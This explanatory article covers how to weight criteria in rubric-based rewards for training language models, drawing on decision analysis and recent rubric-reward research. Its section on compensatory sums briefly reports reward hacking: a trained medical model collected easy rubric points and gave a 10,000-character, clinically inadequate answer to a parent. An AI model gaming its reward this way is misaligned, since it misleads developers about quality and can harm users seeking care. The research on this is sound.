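# Eliciting how much users care about each requirement in a request

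## What it means to weight the requirements in a request

A request to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually asks for several things at once, and the user rarely cares about all of them equally. These differences matter more when the model meets only some of the requirements, and especially in training, where developers often grade a response one requirement at a time and add up the grades. Someone must first give each requirement a weight, which is a number that sets how much it counts toward the total.

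Suppose a tenant's heating has failed, and the tenant asks a model to draft an email to the landlord. The email must:

- (A) ask for repair by Friday
- (B) cite the lease clause correctly
- (C) stay under 120 words
- (D) be friendly

The model produces two drafts that both ask for repair by Friday. Response 1 cites the right clause but is long and sounds cold. Response 2 is short and friendly but gets the clause wrong. Nobody can tell from the list alone which draft is better, because a tenant who expects a dispute needs the clause, while one who has been on good terms with the landlord for ten years may hardly care about it.

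### From a request to a reward

To grade thousands of drafts like these, developers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with weights, for judging responses to one request. A criterion is one checkable thing a response should do, so the tenant's requirement B might become "The email cites the lease clause on heating and gives its number correctly." Experts write some rubrics and language models write others. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model questions from medicine and science, each with a reference answer, and had it write 7 to 20 criteria per question. One question asked how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gave a weight of 5 to recommending the right dose, 3 to showing the calculation steps, and 2 to explaining what one of the blood values meant.

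A second language model, the judge, then reads a response and marks each criterion 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. The marks become a single number, the rubric reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the mark on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between a request with four criteria and one with twenty.

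The reward drives reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives scores and shifts towards what scored well. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, their best variant did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. In that variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, instead of using the formula. The weighted sum, with a fixed number for each of four categories of criterion, did less well overall, and Gunjal and colleagues call such fixed sums potentially brittle. However, a weighted sum lets anyone see how much each criterion counted.

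The weighted sum has spread anyway. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use it as their basic definition of a rubric reward. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) lists science, healthcare, instruction following and agentic tasks (where a model acts through tools) among the areas where rubric rewards have shown promise. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a weighted mean, and *RUBAS* (2026) applies one to agent safety. Large developers seem interested too. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that rubric-guided and similar rewards have a practical role in large-scale training.

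### When the weights decide

Here are the two drafts again, under two sets of weights.

| | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair by Friday | 0.25 | 0.30 | met | met |
| B: correct clause | 0.25 | 0.45 | met | missed |
| C: under 120 words | 0.25 | 0.10 | missed | met |
| D: friendly | 0.25 | 0.15 | missed | met |
| **Reward, equal weights** | | | 0.50 | 0.75 |
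| **Reward, unequal weights** | | | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The judge's marks are the same in both cases, but the winner changes. Both drafts meet requirement A, so its weight cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Response 1 therefore wins exactly when the weight on the clause (B) is larger than the weights on length (C) and friendliness (D) combined. During training, GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so in a group of just these two drafts it would push the model equally hard whichever one wins. If Response 1 wins, the push is towards cold emails with the right clause, and if Response 2 wins, it is towards friendly emails with the wrong clause.

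*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, a request for the capital of France. When all criteria have equal weight, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than a response that correctly answers Paris.

Weights affect a response's score only when it misses a requirement, since a response that meets every requirement scores 1 under any weights. Models often miss some. On the 75 prompts with expert-written rubrics in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the strongest frontier model met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks, and five models did so on fewer than 5%. Developers who train on requests like these are therefore mostly comparing responses that miss different requirements.

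### A weight is an exchange rate

A weight of 0.45 on the clause, with 0.10 on length and 0.15 on friendliness, implies that the tenant would be better off giving up both brevity and warmth to get the clause right. Decision analysis, the field that studies methods for making hard choices, calls this a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. Equal weights imply that every trade-off is one to one, so the tenant would not mind swapping a correct citation for a friendly tone.

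An exchange rate must specify what is being exchanged, and calling a requirement "important" doesn't do that. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, use the same kind of weighted sum to compare engineering designs. They argue that the question of how much someone prefers one measure to another is inadequately defined, and that weights based on importance alone have no mathematical definition. They instead use swing weights, which reflect how much it is worth to move a measure from its worst level to its best. If the worst level gets less bad, the weight should fall, even though the person's values have not changed.

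The word limit, C, has no correct weight until someone says what failing it would look like. An email of 125 words goes slightly over the limit, and the landlord will never notice. An email of 600 words also fails, and the landlord may stop reading before the part about Friday. A tenant could happily accept 125 words in return for the right clause and refuse the same deal at 600. The other requirements have the same problem. Failing D might mean using a brisk tone or insulting the landlord, and failing A might mean writing "as soon as possible" or forgetting to ask for a repair at all.

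Yes-or-no marks do not show how far an email misses the word limit, because 125 words and 600 words both score 0. Finer grades help somewhat. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and on such a scale the 125-word email might earn a 3. The weight then covers the full range from 0 to 4, and someone still has to decide what a 0 means. People do not seem to adjust their weights to the range of outcomes unprompted. In two experiments on methods of assessing weights, Fischer (1995) found that when people rated importance directly, their weights did not respond to that range, although in theory they should.

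Adding weighted marks also lets a response make up for failing any one requirement by meeting others. A third draft could be short, friendly and correct about the lease but never ask for the repair. It would be useless, yet under the unequal weights it would score 0.70, ahead of Response 2 at 0.55. To guarantee that every draft with the request beats every draft without it, A would need more than half of the total weight, which leaves less than half for all the other requirements combined.

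This also happens outside toy examples. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that was trained on medical consultation with a weighted sum of criteria and learned to collect easy points instead of the hard one. Its score on the kind of rubric it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether a response handles the situation properly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

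### Value, difficulty and reliability

So far "importance" has meant value to the user, or how much worse off the tenant is when the email misses a requirement. People who build rubric rewards also raise and lower weights for two other reasons, and the resulting weights can be mistaken for judgments of importance.

One reason to give a criterion more weight is difficulty. *CompoWorld* (2026) increases a criterion's weight with the share of responses that fail it. Suppose 95% of a model's drafts ask for the repair, 30% get the clause right, 80% keep to the length and 95% sound friendly. Ignoring a constant in the formula that evens the weights out a little, the weights are 0.05, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05. The repair request gets a weight of only 0.05, even though it is the purpose of the email. These weights can be sensible for training, since the model has little left to learn about asking for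 the repair, but they don't measure how much the tenant cares about each requirement.

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, compared the weights people had assigned to criteria with how much responses varied on them. They sampled groups of responses to 1,300 prompts from two models and had a judge mark every criterion. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were passed by every response in the group, and another 20–33% were passed by none. Such criteria add the same amount to every reward in the group, so GRPO learns nothing from them, however large their weights. The assigned weights were essentially uncorrelated with how much the responses varied on a criterion. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make a related distinction between how much a criterion should count and how strongly its verdict separates better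 responses from worse ones.

The other reason is that some requirements can be graded more reliably than others. Code can count words, but two judges may disagree about whether a response is friendly. *VerIF* (2025), which trains models to follow instructions, checks length and keywords by program and treats format, content and style as soft constraints, which make up 77.7% of its data. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints from real conversations, removed subjective ones such as "Write a creative response" because judges might grade them inconsistently. Removing a requirement from a rubric has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, however much the user cares about it.

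A criterion's value can also be correlated with how reliably it is judged. In *Autorubric* (2026), two language models judging the same reports agreed on 74.2% of verdicts for nice-to-have criteria, which had the lowest weight, and on about 81% for the rest. The gap is modest, but a developer who removed unreliable criteria would remove the nice-to-have ones more often than the others.

Unreliable grading changes the exchange rate between requirements even when their weights stay the same. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence on the average reward is its weight multiplied by the gap between the average mark for responses that truly meet the criterion and the average mark for those that do not. A program that counts words correctly has a gap of 1. If the judge passes 95% of friendly emails and also 65% of unfriendly ones,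 its gap is 0.30. With the tenant's equal weights of 0.25, the word limit then has an influence of 0.25 and friendliness only 0.075, so the exchange rate is more than three to one instead of one to one.

Trying to fix this by rescaling the marks until every gap is the same can make the rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues rescaled a judge's raw confidence scores this way, using the true labels to get the gaps right, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset. This is partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in the marks. Knowing what the tenant values is therefore not enough to determine which number to put in the formula.

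### Where the weights could come from

There are four main positions on how to get weights that reflect value to the user. Defenders of equal weights hold that estimates of importance are too unreliable to improve on a plain count of the requirements met. Others would have an expert or a language model assign the weights, because someone who knows tenancy law, for example, can see that a wrong clause may defeat the purpose of a tenant's letter to a landlord. A more direct approach is to ask the tenant, who knows whether a dispute is coming and whether the landlord is a friend. Economists and market researchers have long preferred to infer weights from choices. They show people pairs of options that differ in planned ways, record which ones they pick, and use those choices to estimate how much each requirement adds to an option's value, which is called its utility coefficient.

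Several of the disagreements between these positions are about facts. Inferring weights from choices is worthwhile only if people's choices in an experiment reflect what they care about when the email is real. If people reward in responses the same things they say matter to them, a short question would reveal the weights with less effort. The case for equal weights holds until another set of weights better predicts which of two new drafts people will prefer.

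Even perfect measurements would leave two disagreements unresolved. First, tenants differ, so weights averaged over one who is preparing for court and one who has tea with the landlord may suit neither. Second, developers have to decide whether to use a tenant's accurate weights unchanged in the reward, since the model may already have mastered what the tenant values most and the judge may be unable to distinguish a friendly tone from a curt one.

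## The case for weighting every requirement equally

In the 1970s, psychologists made a serious case for equal weighting. They wanted to predict outcomes, such as how well a student would do in graduate school, from a handful of scores. They found that simply adding up the scores often predicted better than weighting them carefully.

### Simple sums against carefully chosen weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared ways of combining the same information in five sets of predictions. In the largest, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to predict whether each of 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. In two others, students at Illinois and at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 graduate students from 10 variables. The fourth set used three variables to predict the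 ratings that Oregon's faculty later gave 111 graduate students. The fifth set predicted the value of ellipses, which experimenters had set by a formula.

The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcome.

| | Human judges | Weights inferred from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
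| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

For the random weights, Dawes randomized only the size and made sure that each variable counted in the right direction. "Regression, new cases" means weights fitted on some cases and tested on others.

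Equal weights beat the human judges in every row. They also beat the weights inferred from the judges' own predictions. That second result doesn't necessarily carry over to inferring a tenant's weights from the tenant's choices, because the judges were predicting something outside themselves, and a psychologist can be wrong about which scores go with psychosis. If the aim is to predict which draft the tenant will prefer, the tenant's choices are direct evidence of the outcome.

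The comparison with regression is closer to the problem of learning weights from data. Equal weights did better in three of the four rows that have a figure, although two of those rows share the same 90 students. They did clearly worse on the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 patients for every score. According to Dawes, fitted weights tend to do worse than equal ones on new cases when there are fewer than 15 or 20 cases per predictor. By that rule, fitting weights for the four requirements in the landlord email would take 60 to 80 judged drafts, and no tenant is going to judge that many. A developer could pool judgments from many tenants, but only by assuming that they care about the same things.

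*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) explains why fitted weights predict less well on new samples than on the original one. Regression fits the weights to everything in the original sample, including noise and a few unusual cases that do not recur in the next. Equal weights are not fitted to any sample, so they do not lose accuracy this way.

Wainer also argues that equal weights lose little accuracy even when the true weights are known. If a single standardised predictor has a true coefficient of 0.9, using any value from 0.8 to 1.0 loses at most 1% of the outcome's variance. For several uncorrelated predictors whose true coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, Wainer puts the expected loss from using 0.5 for all of them at 1/96 of the variance per predictor. The calculation leaves out the density of the uniform distribution, so the correct loss is twice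 that, 1/48 or about 2% per predictor, which is still small. Einhorn and Hogarth, whose 1975 work on unit weights Wainer builds on, did not recommend equal weights when a large sample shows that the true ones differ, and the data on psychiatric patients suggest that they were right.

### When the weights hardly matter

Dawes calls the general pattern a "flat maximum" because changing the weights near their best values barely changes the predictions. How flat it is depends mainly on whether the things being added tend to go up and down together.

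Suppose a rubric has $K$ criteria, each standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across responses, and every pair of criteria has the same correlation $\rho$. Let the weights be $w_j$ and their total $W$. Then the plain sum has variance $K(1+(K-1)\rho)$, the weighted sum has variance $(1-\rho)\sum w_j^2 + \rho W^2$, and the covariance of the two sums is $W(1+(K-1)\rho)$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation between the weighted and the equal scores:

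$$\text{corr} = \frac{W\sqrt{1+(K-1)\rho}}{\sqrt{K\left[(1-\rho)\sum w_j^2+\rho W^2\right]}}$$

Here are the results for four criteria, using the tenant's unequal weights from the earlier example, a steeper set, and the extreme case in which only one requirement matters.

| Correlation between criteria | Weights 0.30, 0.45, 0.10, 0.15 | Weights 4, 2, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
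| 0 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

Training depends on which of two drafts scores higher, and two sets of weights can rank drafts differently even when their scores correlate at 0.94. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 would rank about 11% of pairs differently from equal weights when the criteria correlate at 0.3. The share rises to about 17% at zero correlation and 26% at −0.2.

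So equal weights are fairly safe when requirements tend to be met together and risky when they compete. Yazdani and colleagues fitted a single overall quality score to each response and found that it accounted for 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence between pairs of criteria in real rubrics. This suggests that good responses tend to do well on many criteria at once, although it doesn't show how strong the dependence was to begin with. But some requirements compete by nature. Every sentence about the lease in the tenant's email leaves fewer of the 120 words for everything else, and a firm deadline is hard to write in a friendly tone.

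The formula is reassuring only if every criterion also deserves a positive weight. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, simulated choices between two options, fitting each method on 10 observations and testing it on 10 others. With five almost uncorrelated predictors, equal weights picked the better option more often than regression in four of five settings. With three predictors correlated at about 0.5, equal weights did worse than regression. In the most lopsided setting, they were right 67% of the time, against 79% for regression and 80% for the best single predictor. This is probably because a weak predictor that overlaps with a strong one can deserve a weight of zero or less, so weighting it equally makes the choices less accurate. A requirement that the tenant really wants met never deserves a negative weight, but a criterion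 that a rubric writer added for completeness may deserve a weight of zero.

### Choosing is harder than predicting

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't apply to decisions. Regression is used to predict the value of every option, while a decision-maker only wants the best one. Options that are worse in every way can be rejected without weights. Among the options that remain, one that is better on one attribute must be worse on another, so the attributes are negatively correlated even if they were positively correlated at the start.

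Equal weights can improve on an existing option and still fall far short of the best one, as a case that Dawes had presented as a success for equal weights shows. Denver's police wanted new handgun ammunition, and policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury. Hammond and Adelman, the researchers who advised them, suggested equal weights and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on both counts. But among the 80 bullets that experts had rated, stopping power and low risk of injury had a correlation of −.98, and McClelland calculates that only three bullets could rank first under any weights. If stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7, the bullet chosen by equal weights would deliver only 65% of the attainable value.

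McClelland's alternative, ranking the attributes by importance and using the ranks as weights, takes little effort. In one example, the Automobile Club of Southern California had weighted 11 attributes of cars. Choosing with equal weights led to a car worth 59 points on the club's scale, while choosing with rank weights led to the best of the 24 cars, worth 68.

The same method works on the landlord email. If the tenant ranks the clause first, followed by the repair request, friendliness and length, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Response 1, the cold draft with the right clause, scores 0.7 and Response 2 scores 0.6. The ranking alone therefore gives the same winner as the tenant's full set of weights.

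Training on a rubric reward falls somewhere between predicting and choosing, because GRPO trains the model on the bad drafts as well as the best one. A weak model will produce some drafts that fail every requirement, and equal weights can identify those. As the model improves, more of the remaining differences between drafts are likely to be trade-offs between requirements.

### Splitting a requirement changes its weight

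Another problem with equal weights is that someone must decide what counts as one requirement, and no amount of data would solve this. If a rubric writer splits one requirement into three criteria, its weight triples relative to the others, even if nobody intended it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, which uses a question about longer hours, a response that explained both benefits and drawbacks lost to a less informative one whose recommendation satisfied three overlapping criteria.

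The standard reply is that rubric writers should merge overlapping criteria before adding up scores. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) offers two tests for finding overlap. The first is whether separate criteria give different information or reward the same property again. The second is whether removing a criterion would change what the rubric evaluates or only how it allocates points.

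Suppose a rubric writer splits friendliness into a greeting by name, a word of thanks and a warm closing. All three mostly reward the same property, so they fail the tests and become one criterion again. If the writer splits the lease requirement into identifying the heating clause, giving its number and explaining what it obliges the landlord to do, the first two overlap and can be merged. The third should stay separate, because a draft can cite the right clause but misstate what it requires. The guide likewise has separate checks for whether citations are present and whether they support the claims.

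Assuming that Response 1 passes all the lease checks and Response 2 fails them all, the scores are:

| Rubric, with equal weights | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The four requirements as written | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Friendliness split into three | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Lease clause split into three | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Lease clause split into three, then merged into two | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Merging fixes the friendliness rubric completely. For the lease clause, it produces a tie, and the winner depends on whether citing a clause and explaining it count as one requirement or two. The tests can remove repetition, but they don't determine how finely to divide the remaining requirements. Under equal weights, choosing how finely to divide them also means choosing how much each part of the request matters.

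Another remedy is to fix the weight of each category before dividing it into criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark that grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, does this, so adding checks to a category only divides the same weight among more of them. If each of the tenant's four requirements kept a quarter of the total, Response 2 would still win however many checks the writer added. But finance experts chose the benchmark's category weights. Giving every category the same weight would make the result depend on the user's phrasing instead, since a tenant who asked for an email that is "warm, polite and not pushy" might triple the weight on friendliness without meaning to.

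Statistical methods can do some of the merging. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) deliberately split broad criteria, which takes the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and use a language model to filter out redundant ones. They then estimate how the remaining criteria correlate, transform the marks to remove those correlations, and weight the transformed marks equally. With GPT-4o as the judge, this method reached 73.3% accuracy on one benchmark of response pairs, compared with 70.0% for plain equal weights.

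The correction is only partial. If three criteria are nearly identical and vary as much as the others, the method gives them a combined weight about $\sqrt{3}$ (1.7) times that of one unrelated criterion, compared with 3 times under plain addition. It also cannot distinguish criteria that overlap in meaning from criteria that good drafts happen to satisfy together. If careful drafts both ask for the repair and cite the right clause, the method will reduce the weight on both, even though the tenant wants two separate things.

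*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from several roles and removes only exact duplicates, on the grounds that agreement between roles can signal importance. That is reasonable if the roles are independent, but a model may also write three criteria about tone because they are easy to write. In either case, a requirement covered by several criteria counts for more, so the rubric no longer treats requirements equally.

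Defenders of equal weights can fairly respond that splitting distorts people's weights too. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how weights change when people see an objective in more detail, and earlier experiments suggest that an attribute gets more weight once someone splits it. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn against applying such results to individuals, because they are averages over large groups, and averages tend towards even weights. Still, asking the tenant would not necessarily solve the problem.

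### From test scores to rubric marks

The classical results are about standardised scores, and rubric marks are not standardised. Dawes considers it nonsensical to add variables on different scales without standardising them first. Even when every requirement is marked 0 or 1, the marks can vary by different amounts. If 95% of drafts ask for the repair and 30% cite the right clause, the standard deviations are about 0.22 and 0.46. Standardising would make a missing repair request lower the score about twice as much as a wrong clause, only because the model rarely forgets to ask. Without standardising, both failures lower the score equally, but the clause accounts for more of the differences between drafts' scores. Both methods count as equal weighting, but neither is based on what the tenant cares about.

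Equal weights seem to predict about as well as regression even when the predictors are yes-or-no. Hogarth and Karelaia cite tests on 20 datasets with such predictors, in which equal weights correctly predicted about 69% of new pairs and regression about 68%. But yes-or-no marks create many ties. Four criteria allow 16 patterns of passes and fails, and equal weights give the same score to 27 of the 120 possible pairs of different patterns. For example, a draft whose only failure is not asking for the repair gets the same score as one whose only failure is not being friendly.

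Lengthening a rubric makes weights less important only when responses that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others. Suppose four criteria have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. If the criteria correlate at 0.3, weighted and equal scores have a correlation of 0.94, which rises to 0.98 in a 20-criterion rubric that repeats those weights five times. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation is 0.85 for both rubrics.

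The last difference is that training on a rubric reward changes the model, whereas the formula that predicted the Oregon students' ratings did not change the students. The model in the medical consultations, for example, learned to collect easy points.

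## The case for weights assigned by experts or language models

Equal weights treat a missing repair request and a few extra words as equally bad, though almost anyone can see that the missing request is worse. Supporters of assigned weights conclude that someone who understands the task should separate the essentials from the extras. That could be an expert, such as a tenancy lawyer or a physician, or a language model. Either can set the weights without asking the user anything, and only has to do so once per request because the same weights apply to every response.

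### Points, labels and percentages

HealthBench is an example of experts assigning weights at scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, positive for things a response should do and negative for things it should avoid. The score is the sum of the points divided by the possible total. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that about 86% of the criteria are specific to one question and were written by physicians. The rest come from a list of 34 general criteria, each of which applied to a question if at least two thirds of clinicians agreed that it was relevant.

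A tenancy lawyer using this scheme might give the tenant's email 10 points for requesting the repair, 8 for the right clause, 3 for friendliness and 2 for length, and deduct 6 if it threatens to stop paying rent. Response 1, the cold draft with the right clause, would get 18 of 23 points and Response 2 would get 15. One advantage of using an expert is that they can catch problems the tenant may never have thought about, such as the rent threat.

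It is less clear that two experts would assign the same points. In HealthBench's check on its graders, physicians judge only whether a response meets a criterion (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026), so the check gives no evidence on whether another physician would have given a criterion 8 points instead of 4.

Gunjal and colleagues instead had a language model label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, where a Pitfall criterion is about avoiding a common mistake. They then chose weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The model had also given each criterion its own weight, which can differ greatly from the fixed one. For the question about sodium bicarbonate, the model gave the pitfall a weight of −1 and the essential criteria 5, so the pitfall counted a fifth as much as an essential criterion, compared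 with nine tenths as much under the fixed weights.

Small changes to these numbers can change which response wins. Suppose a model labels the repair request Essential, the clause Important, and length and friendliness Optional. Response 1 then scores 1.7 and Response 2 scores 1.6. If Optional were worth 0.4 instead of 0.3, Response 2 would win with 1.8 under the same labels.

A third approach is to ask a language model to rate each requirement's importance as a percentage. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes checklists written for 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each request, a language model looked at responses of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and gave each item an importance from 0 to 100. The weighted average of a response's grades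 on these items determined which of two responses was better, and training pushed the model towards the better response.

The weights in their published examples are close together. One request asks how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. Explaining the effect has a weight of 100, logical flow 90, covering several effects 80, conciseness 75, and leaving out irrelevant information 75. The last two overlap, and together they have more weight than explaining the effect, which is what the request asks for.

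They also added one identical item to every checklist, because early models had learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. This item, which always has a weight of 100, requires the response to stay on topic and match the tone the context calls for. Tone in the tenant's email would therefore be part of a maximum-weight item before anyone had considered who the landlord was.

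Viswanathan and colleagues found that training on checklists improved a small model on all five benchmarks they used. They varied how they wrote the checklists, how they graded responses and which pairs they kept, but they did not vary the weights, so the improvement could have come entirely from the criteria.

### Training without the weights

To test what their importance labels contributed, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics for about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and scored it on 1,000 others. It scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the importance labels. The 1.6-point difference may well be noise, and they describe the effect as minimal. But HealthBench scores responses using points assigned by physicians, so labels that captured what physicians consider important should have been most likely to help here.

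One likely reason is that the labels barely change the ranking of responses compared with equal weights. In the medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues released, 31% of the criteria are Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfall. For a rubric with this mix, the earlier formula gives a correlation between weighted and equally weighted scores of 0.94 if the criteria are uncorrelated and about 0.985 if they correlate at 0.3. For the dyspraxia checklist, the correlation is 0.99 even if the criteria are uncorrelated.

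More extreme weights did lower the score. It fell to 34.9% when the rubrics kept only the essential criteria, which amounts to giving all the others a weight of zero. The model evidently learned something from the other criteria.

The same experiments give some support to replacing experts with models. Training on physicians' rubrics produced a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer and 32.0% for rubrics written without one. A model can apparently write rubrics about as well as a physician if it has a good answer to work from. No such answer exists for the tenant's email, because the right draft depends on the tenant.

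### Comparing two criteria at a time

Yang and colleagues argue that the problem is how people ask models for weights. To weight ten criteria at once, a model must judge them all together, and models are known to give inconsistent numerical ratings. Deciding which of two criteria matters more is easier, so their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), builds all the weights from pairwise comparisons.

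The method first shows a language model the request, the whole rubric and two criteria, and asks which criterion should carry more weight. It then repeats the question with the criteria in the opposite order, since models tend to favor one position. If both answers pick the same criterion, it counts as $\alpha$ times as important as the other, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number such as 3. If the answers conflict, or the model rates the two equally, the ratio of their importance is 1.

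The ratios go into a table called a pairwise comparison matrix, which Thomas Saaty, a mathematician who worked on decision-making, proposed in 1977. The repair request can be left out here because both drafts meet it. Suppose the model ranks the clause above friendliness and friendliness above length. With a ratio of 3, and the criteria in that order, the matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3 & 3\\ 1/3 & 1 & 3\\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

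The top row records that the clause is three times as important as friendliness and three times as important as length. These ratios cannot all be right. If the clause is worth three times friendliness, and friendliness three times length, then the clause should be worth nine times length. The weights have to be a compromise, and ICW takes them from the matrix's principal eigenvector, the vector $w$ that satisfies

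$$Aw=\lambda_{\max}w$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. In words, each criterion's weight is proportional to the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the weight of the criterion it refers to. Here the weights come to 0.58 for the clause, 0.28 for friendliness and 0.14 for length. The clause ends up worth about 4.3 times as much as length, between the 3 in the matrix and the 9 that the other two ratios imply.

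The eigenvalue also measures how much the comparisons conflict. If the ratios among $K$ criteria are consistent, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $K$, and otherwise it is larger. Saaty's consistency index is $(\lambda_{\max}-K)/(K-1)$, and dividing it by the average index of random matrices of the same size gives the consistency ratio. In the example, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.136, so the index is 0.068 and the ratio is about 0.12. That exceeds Saaty's customary limit of 0.10, even though the model's ranking is sensible. If the model instead contradicted itself by rating the clause above friendliness, friendliness above length, and length above the clause, the ratio would be about 1.15 and all three weights would be equal.

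When the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, ICW shows the model its earlier judgments and reasons and asks about every pair again. It keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent. Yang and colleagues allowed one such round. They also prove that the weights follow the model's ranking whenever that ranking contains no contradictions, so the inconsistency in the example does not affect the order of the weights.

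But the order of the criteria does not determine which draft wins. Response 1 wins if the clause outweighs friendliness and length combined, which it does with a weight of 0.58. If $\alpha$ were 2 instead of 3, the weights would be 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and Response 2 would narrowly win. The method elicits only the order and assumes how much more each criterion matters by fixing $\alpha$, which nothing in the tenant's request determines.

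It also takes more computation than asking a single question. A rubric with $K$ criteria needs $K(K-1)$ comparisons, which is 12 for the tenant's four requirements and 90 for a rubric of ten. On the six benchmarks in the study, GPT-4.1 read an average of 40,000 to 186,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per request. The same weights apply to every response to a request, so the extra computation matters less when a model trains on many responses to the same request.

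### How much accuracy the weights add

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks of response pairs, with the better response in each pair labeled. The methods compared used the same criteria and marks and differed only in their weights. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that a method ranks the same way as the label. The table shows how much each method changed pairwise agreement compared with equal weights.

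| Source of the weights | Range over six benchmarks, in points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model assigns numbers directly | −0.9 to +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Model assigns numbers repeatedly, then averages them | +0.5 to +3.6 | +1.5 |
| Labels of Gunjal and colleagues | +0.1 to +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Lower weights for correlated criteria | +0.9 to +2.7 | +1.7 |
| ICW | +1.3 to +4.2 | +2.6 |

Asking a model once for numerical weights is hardly better than not asking. Coarse labels and repeated answers both work better, which suggests that models can identify what matters to some extent but express it poorly in numbers. Asking about each pair of requirements separately also helped. When Yang and colleagues combined all the comparisons into one question for each display order, the gain over equal weights shrank on every benchmark and disappeared on two.

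Yang and colleagues report their gains mainly as relative improvements, the largest of which, 5.79%, corresponds to the 4.2 points in the table. ICW's lead over the best rival on each benchmark is only 0.2 to 1.3 points. They also chose two settings, the ratio $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold, separately for each benchmark, which could account for some of this small lead. But they found that accuracy was stable for ratios of 2 and above. Averaged over four benchmarks, every such ratio they tried beat the method that lowers the weights of correlated criteria.

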